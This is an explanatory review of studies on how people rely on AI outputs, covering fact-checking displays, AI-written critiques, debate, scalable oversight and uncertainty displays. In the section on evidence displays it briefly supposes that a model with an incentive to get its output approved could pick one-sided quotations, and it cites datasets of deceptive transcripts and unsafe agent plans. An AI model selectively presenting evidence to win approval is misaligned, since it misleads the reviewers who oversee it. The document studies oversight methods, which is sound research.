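By the third wave, the same pool of raters had done more fact-checking for this project and for other teams. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it had risen from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1%, a gain of 6.8 points, which is slightly larger than the earlier gain from showing evidence.

Showing evidence passages no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because practised raters had learned to find such passages themselves. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered average accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Accuracy was also lower with the version that omitted the confidence score, but not significantly.

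This change fits the break-even rule. Skilled raters gain less from a right verdict and lose more from a wrong one, so the display could become harmful without the assistant getting worse.

Practice may explain only part of the rise in unassisted accuracy. All three waves drew on the same 1,918 sentences, so some raters may have seen a sentence before. Raters who found the work difficult may also have stopped signing up. Whatever the cause, a display that helps new raters in a pilot may be useless or harmful a few months later, and an organisation would have to keep testing it against an unassisted group to notice.

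On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller displays led to higher accuracy than evidence did. Showing evidence for the least certain cases and a complete fact-check for the next band up still did not help, because in that next band the AI alone was more accurate than people with any of the displays.

### The cost of checking

Why would people follow a verdict that is so often wrong? One answer is that checking takes effort. Jain and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the view that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off between costs and benefits. In a simple version of this account, a reviewer checks an output when

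$$p \times v > c$$

where *p* is how likely the reviewer thinks it is that checking will reveal an error, *v* is what finding the error is worth to them, and *c* is the effort of checking. A verdict gives the reviewer something to fall back on when the sum comes out against checking.

Explanations can make a reviewer more or less likely to check the AI's output. One that points to the exact line to inspect makes checking easier, which lowers *c*. This would explain the claim in Vasconcelos and colleagues' title, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. But a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may convince the reviewer that there is no error to find, which lowers *p*. Quotations without a verdict also make checking easier, but the reviewer still has to draw the conclusion.

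The DeepMind results support part of this account. Picking out quotations from the search results saves work, and participants did better with them than with no help. The team also raised *v* by offering some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% right. Without the assistant, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049). Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted participants with the same bonus (p < .001), so effort can't be the whole explanation.

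Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher pay reduced over-reliance. DeepMind's test of this was imperfect because the assisted bonus groups ran a week after the unassisted one. Still, participants who wanted to be right seem to have followed the wrong verdicts because the reasoning persuaded them. The timings are consistent with this, since every display made people slower than working alone. Those who saw verdicts were therefore not simply clicking through, although some of the extra time must have gone on reading a longer screen.

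The idea that explanations persuade people while sources inform them predates these experiments. Jain and colleagues credit Si and colleagues (2023) with showing that retrieved passages avoid over-reliance in fact-checking. The 2023 paper's title describes the problem with explanations, *Large language models help humans verify truthfulness—except when they are convincingly wrong*. Si and colleagues also found that contrasting explanations reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, which may be what happened with the two opposing fact-checks.

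In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first asked people to think aloud as they used a language model's answers. In their studies, explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced over-reliance, at least when people noticed them.

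This is consistent with the DeepMind results, where participants over-relied on verdicts even with the quotations and links on the same screen, because the two studies make different comparisons. Kim and colleagues show that an answer with sources is safer than one without them. Jain and colleagues compare using the assistant with having no assistant, and an answer with sources can still be worse than no assistant. Jain and colleagues also never showed quotations and a verdict without reasoning, so their data can't settle how much sources protect people once they have seen a conclusion.

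The finding about inconsistencies is harder to use. A designer could highlight contradictions in an AI's explanation, but a wrong answer can have a consistent explanation. Reviewers might then assume the answer is right because nothing is highlighted.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 journal articles, with 19,774 participants in total, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They also concluded that explanations often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, though they may make a system more acceptable to its users. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review covers only part of the field because it leaves out conference papers, where much of the research on AI interfaces appears.

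Professionals can also be misled by biased AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following its bad advice.

Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the advice independently. The evidence display comes close to that, but its safety depends on who selects the evidence. In the DeepMind experiments, the same model chose the quotations and reached the verdict. The word-for-word check stops the model inventing a quotation, but the model can still leave out the one that matters. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study grew more confident in wrong answers after finding nothing to contradict them, and a one-sided list of quotations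 could have the same effect. The DeepMind data showed little sign of this, but that assistant had been trained to look for evidence on both sides, and a model with an incentive to get its output approved might choose differently.

### Routing and displays on other tasks

Two 2026 studies tested confidence routing and new displays on a much wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain, co-first author of the DeepMind study, led both, so they aren't independent checks on its findings. Neither tested a display that gives evidence without an answer.

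In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 online raters on questions about general knowledge, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority verdicts were right 49.9% of the time. Routing reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

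People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have improved on the model's accuracy by more than 8.9 percentage points. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception transcripts, wrong answers were about as likely as right ones to come with high confidence. Better calibration wouldn't fix this. A model that is right on 77% of such transcripts and reports 77% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use its confidence to distinguish between cases. The DeepMind fact-checker was unusual in having confidence scores that were useful for both purposes.

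Xu and colleagues also showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. With this display, raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model's own answer was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, which was not significant. The team describes this as over-reliance, because raters still adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But they were no less accurate on those questions than raters without the display. The comparison is harder to interpret because all raters were allowed to consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

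The team's reading of individual questions fits the idea that the effort of checking matters. Suggestions helped when they directed raters to the relevant part of a long text, where the raters could quickly confirm an answer. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, raters seemed to accept wrong suggestions as a shortcut, although a careful person working alone could have found the answer.

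The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a larger problem. Its 416 raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe. One display showed three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without confidence scores. Another split the task into parts and filled in those where the model's confidence was high.

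| Majority verdicts of three raters | Unassisted | With the display | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | |
| Three candidates: model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Split task: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% | |
| Split task: model wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The list of candidates rarely helped people recognise when the model's first choice was wrong, which was its purpose. On one set of deception tasks, when the first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11% of the time, even though the screen didn't show which answer the model ranked first. Splitting the task was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a set of questions about different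 cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons are less reliable than the DeepMind ones. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed beforehand. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the candidates and 84.9% with the split task, but only 11 people provided the unassisted ratings for that dataset. "Model wrong" also refers to a separate run of the model, not to the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the separate run could search the web but the assistant couldn't. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers, and the assistant's lack of web search may explain much of that drop.

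Confidence routing did no better in Shi and colleagues' study than in Xu and colleagues'. A perfect router choosing between unassisted people and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, would have reached 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and display. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

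Routing also removed most of the benefit of the displays while leaving some of the harm. A display that helps people agree with a correct model adds little when the router would have accepted the model's answer anyway. But when a display leads someone to repeat the model's mistake, both answers available to the router are wrong. In an analysis of individual raters, showing the candidate answers still lowered the combined system's accuracy by 7.2 points on items the model got wrong.

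Shi and colleagues call evidence-focused displays a promising starting point and want researchers to test them on wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. The DeepMind experiments in which evidence helped used only sentences for which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower.

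## Showing criticism and opposing arguments

An AI that selects the evidence for its own answer may leave out passages that count against that answer. Three displays are designed to show reviewers the case against an answer.

- AI-written critiques: a second model, or another copy of the first, reads the output and lists the faults it finds, each next to the passage it concerns. The reviewer decides which complaints are right. The aim is to reduce missed faults.
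- Arguments for both answers: two copies of a model defend different answers, sometimes over several rounds, and the reviewer picks one. The aim is to counter one-sided persuasion.
- Research questions: the model lists points for the reviewer to look up before accepting its answer. These target confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes.

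### Critiques that list faults

OpenAI ran two early tests of critiques, on models that newer ones have long since replaced. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of longer texts. Reviewers wrote down every fault they could find in a summary. Some also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, ranked by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt one with a click. These reviewers found about 50% more faults than those without critiques, in roughly the same time. The largest increase was in minor faults, but the number of serious ones also rose.

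Reviewers might have been accepting bad critiques, so the team also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and then check whether reviewers had found it. Reviewers caught the flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without (standard error 5 points each).

The people who planted the flaws judged similar shares of complaints valid, 71% for assisted reviewers and 73% for unassisted reviewers. But assisted reviewers made more complaints, so they also made more invalid ones. The published averages imply about 0.62 valid and 0.23 invalid complaints per summary without help, and 0.96 valid and 0.39 invalid with help.

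Finding more faults doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two summaries, human-written critiques improved their accuracy, but AI-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been noise.

Two years later OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded each change. The team asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT on those ratings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that caught it from one that only sounded expert.

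In one example, a program should open only files inside the folder "/safedir", but ChatGPT's code only checks whether a file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer can confirm this in a minute by trying a path such as "/safedir-old/notes.txt".

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

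It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. The team turned this trade-off into a setting. For each program, the software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n$$

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, *n* is the number of passages criticised, and *λ* sets how strongly the software favours long critiques. With a higher *λ*, the software catches more bugs and produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

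Contractors could also start from CriticGPT's critique and delete, edit or add comments. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but listed more invented and trivial faults. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own critiques, but listed fewer such faults. The contractors seem to have contributed mainly by removing bad complaints rather than by finding faults the AI missed.

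In another test, a version of CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the reviewers judging them had just read its critiques. Reviewers didn't confirm a serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers.

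Both main CriticGPT test sets consisted of code with known bugs. The results therefore show that the critic helps people find faults, but not how often a bug invented by the critic would make a reviewer reject correct code. The programs were also short, and OpenAI did not test whether ratings made with the critic's help would train a better model.

### Two advisers instead of one

A reviewer who sees only a critique has to work out whether there is a good answer to it. In a debate, the other side can supply that answer. Two experiments compared debate with advice from a single adviser, using hard questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read.

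In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) mostly used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for a future AI. They could read the story and reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as verbatim. In a debate, two people defended opposite answers. In the comparison condition, one adviser defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time. The team also tried GPT-4 as both debater and adviser.

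*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and advisers throughout, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. The human judges were right 60% of the time without help.

| Study | Who argued | Judge accuracy, debate | Judge accuracy, single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
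| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |

The first gain was barely significant (p = .04). Michael and colleagues also added the single-adviser condition partway through the study, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The result in the last row is firmer, though it comes from judges who had passed a training and selection phase.

GPT-4 may have shown no benefit from debate in 2023 because it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% if it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. A single adviser could therefore mislead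 judges more as models improve.

Both experiments made the adviser wrong half the time. With human advisers, judges resisted 60% of the wrong answers, so *W* was 60%, and their average accuracy of 74% implies that *R* was about 88%. If those rates held, judges whose adviser was right 90% of the time would be about 85% accurate, slightly above the 84% for debate. Judges could therefore be less accurate on average with debate than with a good adviser but still catch far more of the AI's errors, provided that debate works about as well on the questions the AI gets wrong.

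The results also depend on the judges not having access to the story. A single dishonest adviser can leave out the decisive passage. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent who has read the story can quote that passage. This gives the judge facts they couldn't otherwise get, so the gain isn't debiasing under Soll and colleagues' definition. In the DeepMind study, where participants could search the web, two opposing fact-checks made no significant difference.

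Judges who read a debate transcript of at most 900 words got 88% of such questions right, nearly as many as people who can read the whole story, who get about 89%. This suggests that debate can replace a long read when the reviewer has no time for one. But Khan and colleagues limit their claim to settings where debaters can show verified evidence. Without verified quotations, the dishonest side could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. The experiments also don't cover reviewers who have the full text but lack the skill to understand it, such as someone without legal training reading a contract. Even on reading comprehension, Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that neither one nor two turns of argument helped people answer hard questions.

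Fictional stories also ensure that judges have no stake in the answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either side, so the study could not test confirmation bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, and the benefit was clearest for people with mainstream views. Among mainstream judges who started and ended wrong, confidence rose more with a single adviser than with debate (20.0% against 9.9%).

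### When reviewers already trust the AI

Reviewers often also start out believing that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know whether simple displays could counter this belief. They work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger AI.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On 399 exam-style knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

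This suggests that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose they know the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model alone would be right on a share *m* of those. Then they beat the model by

$$k \times (1 - m)$$

If reviewers know 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% of those right, they can raise accuracy by 9 percentage points by correcting the rest, without evaluating any of the model's arguments. If the model gets 98% of them right, the gain shrinks to 0.6 points.

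The reanalysis can't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use. It also doesn't explain the other half of Bowman and colleagues' data, which came from questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. For those questions, the number of messages wasn't significantly related to accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on topics where few participants would know the answer. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban with the help of GPT-3.5. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model, and people who also read both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from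 the model.

In their planned tests, Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing both arguments. In an unplanned analysis, participants who saw both were more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on questions it got right. However, these participants' probability estimates were worse, with an average squared error of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group. The researchers think the other group did better on this measure because it mostly trusted the model confidently, and the model was right three times in four.

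Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model changed its answer during the chat. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Noticing contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

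In the main experiment, freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online. They gave an estimate on each question before reading the answer, after reading it and after their research. Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide that research. In one item, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, on the grounds that it means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream".

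The guidance included good advice to look up both words, but it also included advice to check the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was identical in both options. Checking this phrase could confirm one of GPT-4's claims but gave participants no information about which option was right.

Guidance gave no overall advantage (p = .19). In the first wave of 67 participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues can't tell whether the bonus, other changes to the instructions or the smaller sample explains this. The guided group moved towards GPT-4's answer less than the other group did when the answer was right, but just as much when it was wrong, so the guidance made people warier only of correct answers.

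Poor questions were part of the problem. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after research in both groups, even though participants had recorded a first guess before seeing its answer, and even in the wave with the bonus. Many had counted the lack of a contradiction in GPT-4's favour. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a finding:

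$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{AI right})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{AI wrong})}$$

Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% confident in the AI, which is odds of 3 to 1, and searches for a contradiction. Assume that a search never seems to contradict a right answer. If it would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding no contradiction multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5, and confidence should rise to 94%. If it would expose a wrong answer only 10% of the time, confidence should rise to just 77%. The second case is probably closer for a layperson looking into surgery or the law of evidence for 20 minutes. Confirming the Lojban phrase that both options share multiplies the odds by 1, so it should not change anyone's confidence.

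Another ten people did the same task without AI help and averaged 73%, about the same as the two main groups. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did very badly. These results can't show that GPT-4's answer did harm, because the group was too small and was recruited separately.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple displays on two-option questions with lay reviewers, and did not test debates over several turns. They write that their null results support few conclusions about scalable oversight in general, and that confirmation bias may be weaker where checking is easier, for example when the reviewers are experts. They still recommend that future studies compare any new display with an adviser that defends the answer it believes. At the time, they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which a scalable oversight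 method had beaten such an adviser.

### Criticism a reviewer can check

Criticism helps reviewers most when checking it is much easier than finding the fault themselves. The "/safedir" bug, for example, takes expertise to spot but only a minute to confirm. Reviewers in the summary experiment could check a disputed detail against the original text, and judges in the story debates could read a verified quotation.

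Who chooses the evidence matters more than how much is shown. Judges did worse with a single human adviser than with two human debaters, even though the adviser revealed slightly more of the story per round (402 characters, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined). A second debater has a reason to quote whatever the first left out.

A reviewer who can't check a criticism has to decide which AI to believe. Participants in the preliminary experiment were close to this position, since they read GPT-3.5's arguments about medicine or law with no outside source to consult. Reading both sides made them less willing to follow the model, which seems to have helped when it was wrong. It may have reminded them that another answer was possible without helping them much to tell which one was right. In that case, showing both sides would become harmful if the model were right 95% of the time and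 reviewers still doubted it as often.

Two copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so a false claim can go unchallenged and look stronger because it survived a debate. Even when the debaters were trained humans, the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts. Saunders and colleagues also suspected that their models could recognise some flaws that they couldn't express in a critique.

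Reviewers should therefore be as cautious when a critic finds no fault as when a web search finds nothing. If one output in ten is faulty and the critic catches half of the faulty ones, an output it doesn't flag still has at least a 5% chance of being faulty.

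## Displaying the AI's uncertainty

An uncertainty display indicates how likely a fault is, and perhaps roughly where it is, but unlike a critic's objection, it doesn't give the reviewer a claim to check. Its main advantage is that software can often score every output, or even every word, without running a second model on the text.

### Where the score comes from and how it appears

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, distinguish three ways to measure a language model's uncertainty:

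- Token probabilities: a model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A low probability means that other continuations were plausible, which is often harmless. A programmer could call a variable "total", "count" or "n", so any one name may get a low probability even though all three work. A false statement in familiar phrasing may consist entirely of high-probability words.
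- Agreement among repeated samples: DeepMind's fact-checker got its confidence scores this way. A mistake that the model repeats every time gets a score of 100%.
- The model's own statement: a developer can ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage or in words. Models often overstate it.

An interface can show a 30% chance that an answer is right as a number, as a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", as a red badge or as shading on the doubtful words. Verbal phrases are the least precise of these. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large differences mean much.

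Experiments often change both the source of the uncertainty estimate and the way it is displayed. In Villavicencio's experiment, the score for a whole answer was self-reported by the model, while the shading on single words came from token probabilities. If one group did better, either the source or the display could be the reason. The researchers defend this design by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice.

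### Calibrated scores that don't show where to look

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| B | 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| B | 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| C | 99% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| C | 70% | 200 | 40 | 160 |

Models A and B are perfectly calibrated, while model C is overconfident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

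$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \times |\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m|$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. The error is 0 for A and B, and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 13.2 percentage points for C.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Models B and C both have an AUC of 0.875, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

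A reviewer with time to check 200 answers would find about 40 errors with model A, because its scores don't distinguish between answers. With B or C, the reviewer would check the 200 answers with low scores and find 160 errors. C's score is badly calibrated, but it is as good as B's for deciding which answers to check, and far better than A's. Calibration matters more when the reviewer has to decide whether an answer is safe to accept. A reviewer who accepted the answers that C scored at 70% would be wrong about four in five of them.

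Even with model B, 40 of the answers marked 95% are wrong, and the score can't help reviewers find them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. Confidence scores didn't prevent over-reliance in the DeepMind study either, though the scores varied little on the uncertain sentences.

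### How much of the model's confidence reaches the reader

Most reviewers see no confidence score and have to judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can do this. Across two experiments, 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from token probabilities but didn't show it to participants.

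| Model and question type | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had information about their own errors that their explanations mostly did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

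The second experiment varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But long explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

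Steyvers's team then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments where participants had happened to see the phrase that fit the model's score. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved in this simulation, but no group used such a system.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues don't report this accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

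People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. A reviewer who can reject an output or pass it to an expert doesn't need a better answer, so being better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones might help with oversight more than it helped with these exam questions.

### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot but presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

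Participants who never saw a hedge were right 63.9% of the time. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, a significant gain. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which wasn't significant. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%. An exploratory analysis split accuracy by whether the AI was right:

| Answers shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
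| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges could help only by making people more careful. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged answers.

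Hedges placed at random lower accuracy when the AI is right. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right, so random hedging would raise average accuracy only for an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 74%. These are rough numbers from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that the overall gain depended on the AI being wrong half the time. To be useful with a better AI, hedges would have to appear mainly on wrong answers, which requires a way to tell wrong answers from right ones.

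First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future. A company that sells the AI may therefore be tempted to use impersonal hedges, which had no significant overall effect on accuracy.

### Highlighting the doubtful words

A hedge applies to a whole answer, while highlighting can point to the part that needs checking. One experiment shows that the usefulness of highlighting depends heavily on what the highlights measure. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct code written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each programmer did three tasks with a ten-minute limit: one with no highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers were likely to change.

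To predict those changes, the team asked nine other programmers to fix the same code, so that six people worked on each task. The team then highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. In one task, Codex's code added a stray "0" to every result. The edit-based display highlighted only that "0", while the probability-based display highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

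| | No highlights | Token probabilities | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Share of highlighted tokens changed | | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Share of the same tokens changed without highlights | | 23.2% | 46.5% |

Programmers were significantly faster with predicted edits than with token probabilities. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = .145), and the time limit affected all of these results. Highlighting low-probability tokens hardly changed what people edited, which suggests that people pay little attention to colour alone once they see that it marks correct code.

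The predicted edits were based on corrections to the same code used in the experiment, so they came close to an answer key. A general version would have to learn from past edits to other code, and it would miss mistakes that programmers usually fail to notice. Since every piece of code contained errors, the experiment also can't show whether highlights lead people to change code that was already correct.

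*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) separated good advice from bad. The study asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admissions test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the advice unaltered. Another saw it with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain tokens highlighted, and a fourth saw it without the final answer, which they had to work out from the reasoning. The highlighting was strong red for tokens with a probability below about 37% and pink for those between 37% and 61%.

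On the logic questions, highlighting significantly increased how often people stuck with their own answer when the advice was bad. They also followed good advice less often, though not significantly. Leaving out the answer showed the same pattern. In the bean task, highlighting made people significantly less willing to adopt good advice in full. None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy in either task.

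Bo and colleagues measured reliance as the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. This ratio can rise when a display only makes people more cautious. If people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, the ratio is 1.5. If a display lowers both rates by 20 points, the ratio rises to 2, even though the rejection rate has increased equally for good and bad advice. Even on this measure, highlighting made no significant difference.

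The reminder to verify was the only change that significantly raised the ratio, and only on the logic questions, where people followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. This result is better than most research on general warnings would predict, but it rests on two questions per person. The researchers expect that people would stop noticing the same reminder after a while.

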